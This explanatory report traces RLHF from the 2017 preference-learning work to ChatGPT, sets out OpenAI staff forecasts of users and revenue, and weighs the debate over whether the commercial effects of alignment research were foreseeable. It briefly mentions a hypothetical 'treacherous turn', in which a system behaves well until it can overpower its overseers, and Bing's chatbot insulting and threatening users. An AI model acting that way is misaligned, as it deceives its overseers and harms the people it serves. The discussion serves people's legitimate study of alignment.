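# ChatGPT's reception as a forecasting miss about the commercial gains from alignment research

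## What OpenAI released and why it counts as a product of alignment research

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an American AI company, released as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. Its uptake was at least ten times what most people at the company had guessed. OpenAI had tuned the model behind it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. RLHF was largely the work of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, often because they worry about what much more powerful systems might do with the wrong objective. People in the field have since argued about whether they should have foreseen that the technique would end up in a very successful commercial product.

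### What a base model does

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet, to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A base model has had only this training. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, is the most important base model for the early part of this history.

Base models are awkward to use because the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that such models "basically do autocomplete". A base model given only a question might respond with more questions, so users had to write careful prompts with examples to get good results.

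In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its RLHF-tuned version of GPT-3, in the post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. The post compares how the two models responded when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT began explaining that people went to the moon. GPT-3's list is a reasonable guess at what might follow the prompt on a web page, since such exercises often appear in groups.

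The accompanying paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives a similar example in which GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog and replied with three more story ideas. The researchers say they chose these prompts to make a point, and that GPT-3 could perform such tasks when prompted more carefully. In the printed example of a question about code, GPT-3 replied with a list of multiple-choice options, but it gave a real answer to that question about half the time. GPT-3 was therefore able to do these tasks, but an ordinary user could not count on it to do them.

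### How RLHF works

Ouyang and colleagues prepared a set of prompts, then trained InstructGPT in three steps. The moon-landing request can illustrate these steps, with invented answers and scores.

In a demonstration, a contractor reads a request and writes a good reply, such as three plain sentences about astronauts, a rocket and a walk on the moon. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and do the later judging. The demonstration set held about 13,000 prompts. Some came from customers, and the contractors wrote others because users of the ordinary GPT-3 models seldom sent plain instructions. OpenAI then trained the base model further to imitate the example replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

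**Comparisons and a reward model.** The fine-tuned model now produces several replies to the same request. Reply A is accurate and suits a child. Reply B is accurate but full of engineering terms, reply C changes the subject to Mars, and reply D gets the facts wrong. A contractor ranks them. Each ranking covered four to nine replies, so it yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to give any reply a single number. Training adjusts it until the gap between two numbers matches the odds that a person would prefer one reply to the other. In symbols, the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is

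P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted probability is about 73%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the contractor's actual choice. It comes to 0.31 if the contractor did prefer A and 1.31 if the contractor preferred B, so wrong predictions push the scores harder than right ones.

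In the optimisation stage, the language model answers new prompts and the reward model scores each answer in place of the contractors. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels.

There is a complication here, because a reward model is only an approximation of what people think, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything they have judged. An optimiser with a free hand will find strange answers that score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the supervised model:

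reward = r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)),

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the tuned model and the supervised model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose tuning has made some answer a hundred times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 that answer loses 0.46 points, and it stays attractive only if the reward model rates it well above the alternatives.

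All this took little computation compared with training the base model. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computing work) and the largest RLHF model took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. For this reason, OpenAI described the procedure as one that "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do but has little ability to teach it anything new.

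### From video games to a chatbot

Researchers had trained machines on human ratings and preferences for years before OpenAI took up the idea. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint paper by OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind, cites such work back to 2011 and made the approach practical for large neural networks. Its experiments used systems that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Non-experts watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and said which they preferred. A reward model learned from their choices, and the system trained on the model's scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement the researchers did not know how to score with a hand-written rule.

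Paul Christiano, the first author, meant to move on to language models at once, and has said he hoped to finish a version in the first half of 2018. An early trial with Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, in mid-2017 used an older type of network and did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined the company that year, was more convinced that they should work on language, and he built a larger team in 2018. The first result was *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style from only 5,000 comparisons. Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source, possibly because some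 contractors checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied text.

The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), addressed that weakness largely by supervising the human judges better. The researchers trained contractors closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and measured how often the contractors agreed with them (77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another). Their models, which were in the style of GPT-3 and had up to 6.7 billion parameters, wrote summaries of Reddit posts that judges preferred to the posters' own. Christiano, who had taken over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, thought the technique now looked ready for products. Some of his colleagues began applying it to OpenAI's commercial service, an effort that Ryan Lowe came to lead. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to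 work on theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him.

From January 2021, some of OpenAI's customers could use an early InstructGPT trained on demonstrations alone. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its service for developers. The company noted that it had trained the versions on sale with the same human feedback data as the models in the paper, but by a slightly different method. This difference matters for judging what RLHF in particular contributed. According to a blog post by the data-labelling company Scale AI, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained the later model text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly scored samples, and used RLHF proper only for its successor, text-davinci-003. OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 two days before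 ChatGPT.

ChatGPT came out of a parallel project. Schulman's group had built WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser, and had concluded that its successor should hold a conversation because people want to ask follow-up questions. They started from a GPT-3.5 model, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and said it had used the same methods with small changes in how it gathered data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI repeated the cycle several times. Schulman thought the conversational format also helped the labelling. He told Patel that completing a text helpfully is a vague task, but people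 have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

### Why its authors regarded it as alignment work

The papers state their motive from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues argued in 2017 that a hand-written reward function for a task like cleaning a table will often produce behaviour that satisfies the function but not the person who wrote it. They tied this to then-recent worries about AI systems whose objectives conflict with human values, and suggested that a way to communicate our real objectives to these systems would be a significant step towards addressing those worries. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that made-up facts in a summary are low-risk and easy to spot, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more important mistakes.

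Christiano has explained his reasons for working on RLHF in more detail. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it towards the actions they rated highly. He contrasted this with trying to write down formally what humans value. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. He was more interested in remedies such as iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them judge work they could not judge alone. But every remedy on his list involved learning from expensive human judgment, and before 2017 most of the machine-learning researchers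 he talked to thought even the basic version impractical. He worked on RLHF to remove that obstacle and to get others interested in methods that went beyond the basic version. He also rejects the idea that any improvement to RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

By 2022 the researchers had added the practical argument that developers would have a reason to keep using unaligned models if the aligned ones were less capable. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted a method with a low "alignment tax", their term for the performance a model loses in becoming better aligned. Their first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Their concern for safety thus gave them a reason to make the method attractive to companies. They accepted that working on current products had a drawback,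 since it did not confront them with problems that arise only in systems more capable than people.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that companies had long tuned models on human data for their own purposes. They distinguish their own work by its aim, which was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models and not merely to improve performance on one company's task. That difference need not matter to a customer who finds the result more useful. ChatGPT also owed a great deal to other research. The GPT-3.5 model underneath came from the effort to train ever larger models, and PPO is a general-purpose algorithm. Alignment research supplied much of the method for turning that model into an assistant.

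### Direction, size and the question in dispute

In this report, an alignment-derived product gain is the use, revenue or investment that a product attracts because of a technique developed to make models do what people want, and would not have attracted without it. Not all of ChatGPT's success counts as this kind of gain, since a free chatbot with a good base model and a simple web page would have attracted some users anyway.

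A capability externality occurs when safety research has the side effect of speeding up AI capabilities or investment in AI. A product gain becomes an externality when, for instance, its revenue pays for larger models or its success attracts competitors. Dual-use risk is the risk, judged before anyone knows the outcome, that safety work will also advance what it was meant to guard against.

A forecast of such an effect can be wrong about its direction or size. Someone who predicted in 2020 that RLHF would make language models less useful to customers would have been wrong about the direction, while a forecaster who expected a modest boost to sales, and then saw a very large one, would have been wrong only about the size. An error in size can be just as serious. If a researcher values a project's safety benefit at 5 and expects it to do 1 unit of harm by speeding up AI, the project looks worthwhile,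 but if the harm turns out to be 10, it was a bad idea. A forecast of "too small to matter" is harder to classify, and much of the dispute over RLHF is about people who are said to have made that forecast.

How well anyone could have judged ChatGPT's commercial gains before the outcome was known depends on how much of the gain came from RLHF, how much the launch added to AI investment that was already growing, and whether anyone had the means to forecast either amount. This matters beyond ChatGPT because researchers have to make the same kind of judgment whenever they choose a safety project.

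## What people at OpenAI expected and how far off they were

In the days before ChatGPT came out, several OpenAI employees guessed how many people would use it. Most of the guesses that journalists have since published were in the tens of thousands, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The guesses were about the first days or weeks of a free service, so they are only indirect evidence about its commercial value. OpenAI's revenue forecasts are more direct evidence, and they were off by a smaller factor.

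### The guesses

The best-known figure comes from The Atlantic, which reported in November 2023 that some of the employees who knew about the launch had bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and that the highest bet was 100,000. The magazine's source was a single unnamed employee. It also reported that many employees outside the project, including people in safety roles, did not realise that the launch had happened. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduces the passage on his blog.

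A year later, The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* described a Slack poll in which most OpenAI employees guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested a million, others replied that this was wildly optimistic. The article does not give the period the poll covered.

OpenAI prepared server capacity for 100,000 users, the same number as the highest bet, according to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*.

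Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expected ChatGPT to get little attention. He hosted drinks for the team on 29 November, the night before the launch, and according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) he expected "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". The passage, which New Savanna's *Cage match in valley 2 google suits up* (2023) reproduces, reads as Brockman's own recollection to the reporters a year later. The day after the Times article, Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) retold it as something he had said to his staff. Colleagues could confirm the prediction if he said it aloud, but otherwise his memory is the only evidence.

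Sam Altman, the chief executive, described his expectation only afterwards. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) quotes him telling investors on 12 January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", or about a tenth of the response.

The table compares each forecast with the million users of the first five days, except where it gives another period.

| Forecast | Who reported it, and when | How many times larger the result was |
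|---|---|---|
| Betting pool, highest bet: 100,000 users in the first week | The Atlantic, November 2023, quoted by Willison | At least 10 |
| Slack poll, most guesses: 10,000 to 50,000 users, period unknown | The Verge, December 2024 | 20 to 100 |
| Slack poll, the "wildly optimistic" guess: 1 million users, period unknown | The Verge, December 2024 | About 1 after five days, at least 30 after two months |
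| Server capacity for 100,000 users | Karen Hao, 2025 | About 10 |
| Brockman: one tweet thread with at most 5,000 likes | The New York Times, December 2023 | No common unit |
| Altman, looking back: a tenth of the response | Kahn, January 2023 | 10, on his own estimate |

The figure for the betting pool is a minimum because the bets covered seven days and ChatGPT reached a million users in five. The Slack figures assume that employees were guessing about the first week, which is the interpretation most favorable to them. If they meant the first two months, the lowest published estimate of users at that point, 30 million, was 600 to 3,000 times what most of them guessed.

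Altman's remark implies that he expected about 100,000 users, a tenth of a million, which is close to the highest bet in the pool. He may have been that optimistic, since he had pushed for the release. But he made the remark six weeks after the event, and people's memories of their estimates tend to drift towards the outcome once they know it.

### How many people came

The first million is the most reliable of the user figures, because OpenAI could count its own accounts. Brockman announced it in a tweet. Kahn notes that Facebook took ten months to reach the same number.

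The figure for the second month is much less certain. The Swiss bank UBS estimated in February 2023 that ChatGPT had reached 100 million active users in January, which would make it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Fox Business' *ChatGPT's wild first year* compares this with the nine months TikTok took to reach that number and the two and a half years Instagram took. The 100 million is an outside estimate, though people still repeat it as if OpenAI had published it. Also in February, The New York Times reported, from two people with knowledge of the figures, that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought this report much more reliable. He traced the 100 million to Similarweb, which estimates web traffic partly from data collected by browser extensions.

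Both numbers have been in use since then. The New York Times itself wrote in December 2023 that the total had passed 100 million within a few weeks of the launch, while The Verge was still using 30 million a year after that. The numbers may also measure different things, because a person who opened the site once without making an account could count as a visitor but not as a user. The choice between them changes the two-month figure by a factor of about three, which hardly matters for judging how wrong the staff were. If a typical guess was meant to cover two months, it was too low by a factor of at least 600 on either number.

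ChatGPT kept growing for years. OpenAI claimed about 100 million weekly users in late 2023, and The Verge reported 300 million in December 2024. In September 2026, Brockman said a billion people used ChatGPT every week in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. It would be unfair to judge the guesses of November 2022 by these totals, because nobody had bet on the fourth year and OpenAI had replaced the underlying model many times by then.

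### Why the staff expected so little

OpenAI nearly did not release the chatbot. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues decided in autumn 2022 to shelve it and work on chatbots for particular fields. Brockman told the magazine, "None of us were that enamored by it." Kahn adds that the specialist chatbots ran into trouble partly because OpenAI lacked suitable data to train them. They also failed to catch on inside the company, and in November OpenAI went back to the general one. Brockman told Kahn that the release was almost a last resort and that he had doubted it would work.

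OpenAI's decision to shelve the chatbot is better evidence of low expectations than any bet that staff later recalled. If the company had foreseen a million users in five days, it would hardly have put the product aside in favour of tools for narrower groups. The decision also used up staff time, since work on those tools took part of the autumn.

Some of the doubt came from tests of the product. According to The Verge, the team shared a prototype with about 50 friends and relatives, and Nick Turley, now head of product for ChatGPT, emailed each of them every day. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, recalls that about 10% of them, or some five people, used it daily. Two of these were company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman gave a bleaker account in the Stratechery interview, remembering about 200 testers whom OpenAI had to pay to use the chatbot. He had told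 Kahn that testers did not take to it as hoped because they were unsure what to talk to it about.

John Schulman and Fedus remembered the same period more favourably. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) draws on interviews with four of the people behind the chatbot, conducted for MIT Technology Review three months after the launch. Schulman said the testers had positive impressions, and Fedus said the private trial had made the team confident that people might enjoy the product. The Verge's figures are consistent with both accounts, since most of the 50 testers drifted away while a few could not stop using it. Such a test can roughly indicate how many people will keep using a product once they have tried it. It reveals almost nothing about how many will hear of it, and the employees were betting on how many people would try it.

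Earlier chatbots had also done badly. OpenAI had demonstrated one at Microsoft's 2022 developer conference and attracted almost no interest. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, then withdrawn it within days because it invented research. Fedus told Heaven he knew the odds were against them because so many people had tried to build a general-purpose chatbot. Christina Kim, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Verge that the team expected either indifference or contempt.

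Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, told Heaven that developers had already been able to use the same basic models for almost a year when ChatGPT launched. Their response to InstructGPT had been much weaker than the response to ChatGPT. An employee judging by that earlier response would have expected only modest interest in a similar model with a chat window.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* summarises a December 2023 CNBC interview in which Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said the executives spent an entire meeting on whether to release ChatGPT at all, a few weeks before the launch. People were unsure whether it was right, or worth their time. OpenAI was short of the specialised chips that run its models, and it saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman argued for trying it because he thought there was something important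 and personal about exchanging text with the models. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, about two weeks before the end of November.

### Why GPT-4 was supposed to be the real moment

OpenAI's leaders expected the next model, GPT-4, to be the one that impressed the public. It finished training in about August 2022, according to Brockman, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. He says it was obvious from the first conversation that GPT-4 would change the world. It could answer almost any question sensibly and scored 5, the top mark, on the AP Biology exam. He saw launching ChatGPT first as a way to build and test the system for serving users, so that it would be ready for GPT-4 a few months later.

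Having GPT-4 also made it harder for the staff to judge GPT-3.5. Brockman says that whenever OpenAI has a new model, its people focus on the flaws of the old one and cannot imagine anyone wanting it. He called the failure to see that people would love GPT-3.5 "my prediction error". Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, had made a similar point to Heaven in 2023, saying that the staff spent so much time with the models that they forgot how surprising the models could be to other people.

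This explanation predates the 2026 interview. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* reports a post Brockman wrote on ChatGPT's first anniversary, saying the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4. Evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he co-founded, also fits. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes Helen Toner, a board member at the time, who testified that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. She said one of her colleagues took his duties more seriously afterwards because the technology seemed to be advancing. On 24 August, Altman showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's senior technical people at Bill Gates's house.

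If the explanation is right, the staff's error was partly about timing. They expected a strong public reaction in the spring, to a better model, but it came in December, to one they had grown tired of. Their numerical guesses about ChatGPT were still wrong, but someone who bet low on ChatGPT could have expected that language models tuned to be helpful would eventually be worth a lot.

### What the builders said afterwards

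Everyone Heaven interviewed was surprised, though not all of them had expected failure. Schulman had thought people would find the chatbot intuitive and that it would gain a following, but he did not expect "this level of mainstream popularity". Fedus had been hopeful because of the trial and was surprised at how well the public received it. Both were right that the public would like it but underestimated how much. Kim's recollection and Brockman's remark about last resorts suggest that others were unsure whether the public would like it.

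Leike said the response had been overwhelming and that the team did not understand what was driving it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Kahn that it was "definitely surprising". Both were in a position to know and their statements sound sincere, but neither statement includes a number. Either of them could have said the same thing after expecting 5,000 users or 500,000.

### Revenue

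OpenAI's financial forecasts were less far off. In January 2023, Kahn saw company documents that put 2022 revenue at just under $30 million and expected spending at about $545 million, most of it on computing. The documents included forecasts of $200 million in revenue for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024.

The forecast for 2022 was nearly exact. The Information, a technology news site, later reported revenue of $28 million for the year, according to Fox Business. ChatGPT was free and came out only a month before the year ended, so the revenue came mainly from developers and businesses paying for OpenAI's earlier products. The instruction-tuned models had been on sale all year, yet the company earned only about a twentieth of what it spent.

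OpenAI's 2023 revenue forecast of $200 million was far too low. By October, Altman was telling staff that the company was taking in more than $100 million a month, or $1.3 billion a year at that pace. That is six and a half times the forecast, but the comparison overstates the miss because revenue was presumably lower earlier in the year. For 2024, The Verge reported revenue of $4 billion, against a forecast of just over $1 billion.

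The revenue forecasts missed by a factor of roughly four to six, while the typical guess about users missed by a factor of 20 to 100. The comparison favors the revenue forecasts, which may have been made with more information. Kahn writes that OpenAI was counting on ChatGPT to draw in customers, so whoever made the forecasts may already have seen the launch and its first million users, or at least had planned for it. The guesses about users were made the week before the launch.

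One commercial expectation from before the launch is known from one side of a lawsuit. In a filing quoted by Heath, Musk's lawyers state that OpenAI began negotiating a new $10 billion investment with Microsoft in summer 2022, and that Microsoft required it to reach $100 million in revenue first. That target was about three and a half times what OpenAI earned that year. About fifteen months after the talks began, OpenAI was earning that much every month. The size of the proposed investment also shows that Microsoft already thought OpenAI's models could be worth a great deal, even though the company's sales were still small.

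Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in the Musk case, set a target return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Microsoft drew them up around or after ChatGPT's launch, so they don't show what it would have expected from GPT-4 alone. But its negotiators had been talking to OpenAI for months by then, and ChatGPT may only have raised an estimate that was already high.

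### How far to trust the accounts

Almost all the forecasts come from what people recalled after the launch. Altman's recollection is the earliest, from six weeks after. An account of the betting pool, from one anonymous person, was published a year after the launch, and an account of the Slack poll two years after. Nobody has published the poll itself, which should still exist in the company's message archive unless someone deleted it.

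The accounts also disagree. One gives 100,000 as the highest bet, but in another someone on Slack suggested a million. There may have been two contests, or the million may have been a remark rather than a bet. The testers were 50 friends and relatives in one account and 200 paid strangers in another, though both groups may have existed. Motives for the launch differ too. Brockman stresses the need to test the infrastructure, while The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* describes Altman pushing to beat competitors and to see how people used the tool, despite staff worries about readiness. A company racing to be first must have expected to gain something, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of one popular tweet.

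OpenAI's people also have reasons to say that ChatGPT's success surprised them. A humble launch that became a sensation is good publicity, and surprise is a useful excuse when critics accuse the company of releasing a powerful system carelessly. Kahn mentions a more cynical possibility, that OpenAI timed the release to help a large funding round then under way. OpenAI told him the timing was coincidental.

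OpenAI's actions before and after the launch support the claim that it was surprised, and they are harder to embellish than a remembered bet. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the Thanksgiving season, and Turley says he would certainly not have shipped it just before a holiday week if he had known it would be important. Users in Japan overwhelmed the site within hours. Brockman recalls that the login system became a bottleneck and that the code running the model was inefficient, although OpenAI's researchers already had faster versions, which engineers hurried into service. A team expecting heavy demand would probably have installed the faster code in advance. Other engineers took computing power from different projects.

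The shortage of capacity may not show that OpenAI expected few users. According to Lightcap, OpenAI was already short of chips before the launch, so it might have prepared for 100,000 users because it could spare no more capacity. A chip shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI left the faster code unused, since that code would have let the same chips serve more users.

The litigation has produced some material written at the time, but apparently no forecast of user numbers. Gizmodo's *Document Disclosures Reveal Microsoft's Influence as OpenAI Became a Revenue-Crazed Behemoth* quotes text messages from January 2023 in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked Altman when he would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman hoped to be ready by the end of the month. He said the only real reason to hurry was that they were "so out of capacity" and were giving users a bad experience. The messages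 confirm that demand exceeded server capacity two months after the launch, and suggest that OpenAI introduced the $20 monthly subscription partly to ration access.

According to the testimony, the board also did not know about the release in advance. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, agreed under questioning that this was one of the incidents behind the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Altman may not have told the board because he thought the launch was minor, or because he gave it too little information in general, as the directors complained, so his silence is weak evidence of what he expected.

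The description of the August 2022 dinner at Gates's house comes from an exhibit, a draft of an unpublished book by Nadella and a co-author that was in development in 2023. The draft calls the demonstration a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4, but the writers evidently applied the name in hindsight. By Turley's account, the team had been calling the chatbot "Chat with GPT-3.5" before settling on ChatGPT in a split-second decision.

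One prediction survives in its original form, in a short series of tweets that Altman wrote on launch day and Willison reproduces. Altman called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations and said he thought "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", but he gave no number or date.

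## The view that the direction was foreseeable and was foreseen

The fullest statement of the view that researchers could have predicted the direction of RLHF's commercial effect, and that some did, is in comments Oliver Habryka wrote in January and February 2023. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was replying to a post there by Paul Christiano, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). Christiano defended his work on RLHF and wrote that the technique did not yet matter much to what AI companies earned. Habryka replied that he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT. He said he had spent two years arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and that the people who favoured the research had not believed him.

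### The commercial-bottleneck argument

A commercial bottleneck is the problem that most holds back sales of a technology at a given time. Habryka thought that for language models the bottleneck was control. His reasoning, which he spread over several comments, goes roughly like this:

1. Language models were already good enough to be useful. Habryka saw RLHF as about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he thought that turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT had taken little computing power.
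2. Companies could not build successful chatbots from these models because they could not stop them saying controversial things. He called this the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.
3. RLHF gave developers a flexible way to control what a model says. He expected that writing enough good examples for a model to imitate would have been much more laborious and would have given them less precise control.
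4. RLHF therefore removed the bottleneck, and anyone who understood the other three points could have expected it to increase sales.

He told Christiano that this flexibility was "the whole reason for why you are working on it". Alignment researchers want methods that make models do what people want, and companies will pay for such methods. On this view, the direction of the effect was foreseeable without market research.

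The argument depends on companies caring more about a chatbot's worst answers than its average ones. Suppose a company earns one cent from each conversation but loses $1,000 whenever one ends up in the newspapers. If that happens once in 10,000 conversations, the company loses nine cents per conversation on average. If training cuts the rate to once in a million, the company makes 0.9 cents. The training has made the chatbot profitable to release without adding to its knowledge.

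Another participant guessed that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning are about equally good at producing good answers, but that RLHF is considerably better at preventing bad ones. A user objected that he asks ChatGPT for five answers and keeps the best, so the worst one hardly matters to him. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for a public chatbot released under a large company's name, and weaker for a tool whose users check its output.

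The claim that embarrassing output held chatbots back has mixed support. Meta's withdrawal of Galactica fits it, as does OpenAI's effort, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, to build a chatbot that journalists could not trick into making racist statements. But OpenAI's earlier chatbot drew almost no interest, and staff doubts about ChatGPT mostly concerned whether people would want it. Christiano thought the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

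In February 2023 Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as new evidence. The chatbot, which users called Sydney, had been insulting and threatening some of them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka wrote, the next best method had produced an "economically unviable" product, and he predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the model badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, and neither of those used RLHF. Habryka called this plausible but offered to bet against it. Since the comparison rests on a guess about Microsoft's methods, it is weak evidence for either side.

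Habryka also recalled Christiano's main objection from before the launch, which was that if language models needed RLHF to become very profitable, researchers who cared mainly about capabilities would already have been working on it, and they were not. Their absence was much weaker evidence that RLHF had no commercial value than it would be in an industry where thousands of firms are looking for an advantage, because in 2021 only a few laboratories had a model on which anyone could test the idea.

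### Written warnings from before the launch

A dated prediction is better evidence of foresight than a memory, since nobody can adjust it after the event. The clearest one is in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020), which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published on 19 November 2020. He scored ten fields on how much they would help prevent human extinction or a comparable disaster, and gave preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, 1 out of 10. He expected companies to use it mostly to model consumers well enough to make products people want to use and advertisements people want to click on. He wrote that progress in alignment would also bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving society less time to agree on treaties to govern them.

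Critch also gave a rough date. In 2011, after months of thinking about a talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he had concluded that deep learning was going to take off. He now had a similar worry about preference learning and alignment in the 2020s and 2030s. He was right about the family of methods and the decade, and broadly right that the methods would speed up product releases. His examples were general consumer products and advertising, and he did not estimate the size of the effect.

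In 2020, Critch scored preference learning at 1 out of 10 for neglect, and he expected 0 by 2030, because advertisers had always needed it. If companies were going to do the work anyway, alignment researchers who joined in would have changed little. Habryka's warning differs from Critch's because Habryka believed these researchers had changed a great deal.

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano questioned a related claim, that progress in robustness (the study of how to keep systems working when conditions change) would mostly get products released sooner. If a company releases a product once it is right 99% of the time, better robustness research gets it to 99% earlier, but customers still receive a product that is wrong 1% of the time. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed, so the research would lead to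 a product that was more reliable as well as released earlier. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he was content to treat it as the only factor.

In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy addressed the commercial objection directly. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) urges researchers to get the best possible performance from existing large models on tasks where success is hard to define, such as giving medical advice. Cotra suspected that GPT-3 had learned enough to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead. Like Habryka, she assumed that the model already had the ability and that someone had to draw it out.

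One objection she answered was that this sounds suspiciously close to maximising profit. She agreed that the two overlapped but gave three differences. Her researchers would leave models the same size, whereas she expected companies would often find it cheaper to make them bigger. Her researchers would also choose difficult tasks and look for methods that work across many subjects and on much larger models, whereas she expected companies to choose easy tasks and rely on tricks suited to one application. She wrote that a clean, general technique is rarely the most profitable one at a given moment.

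ChatGPT is a strong counterexample to that expectation, since the general assistant attracted the public after OpenAI's specialist chatbots had stalled. Cotra correctly saw that the research and commercial products had some of the same aims, but she underestimated the commercial value of generality, which she had expected to distinguish the two.

Cotra also asked whether useful demonstrations would draw more money into AI. She put total spending on AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times the spending on the kind of alignment research she had in mind. An extra dollar for that research would need to attract about $100 of other AI investment to speed up both by the same proportion. She thought this was unlikely but possible, and admitted that exciting demonstrations were more likely than written arguments to attract investors.

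Habryka put ChatGPT's effect on AI investment at roughly $10 billion and credited RLHF with at least half of that. On those figures, RLHF exceeded Cotra's ratio if the research behind it cost less than $50 million, which it probably did, given how little labour and computation InstructGPT needed. But the comparison depends on Habryka's estimate, which Christiano disputed, and Cotra was writing about future projects more ambitious than InstructGPT.

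Habryka recalled that the people he argued with between 2021 and 2023 did not defend RLHF by saying that others would do it anyway, and that they thought it plausible it would not happen without them. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* also provides some support for this. In it, Cotra wrote that, without Christiano, there would quite possibly have been no paper on human feedback of similar scale and quality for another year or so. Researchers who take credit for that year are also responsible for any commercial effect of having the method early.

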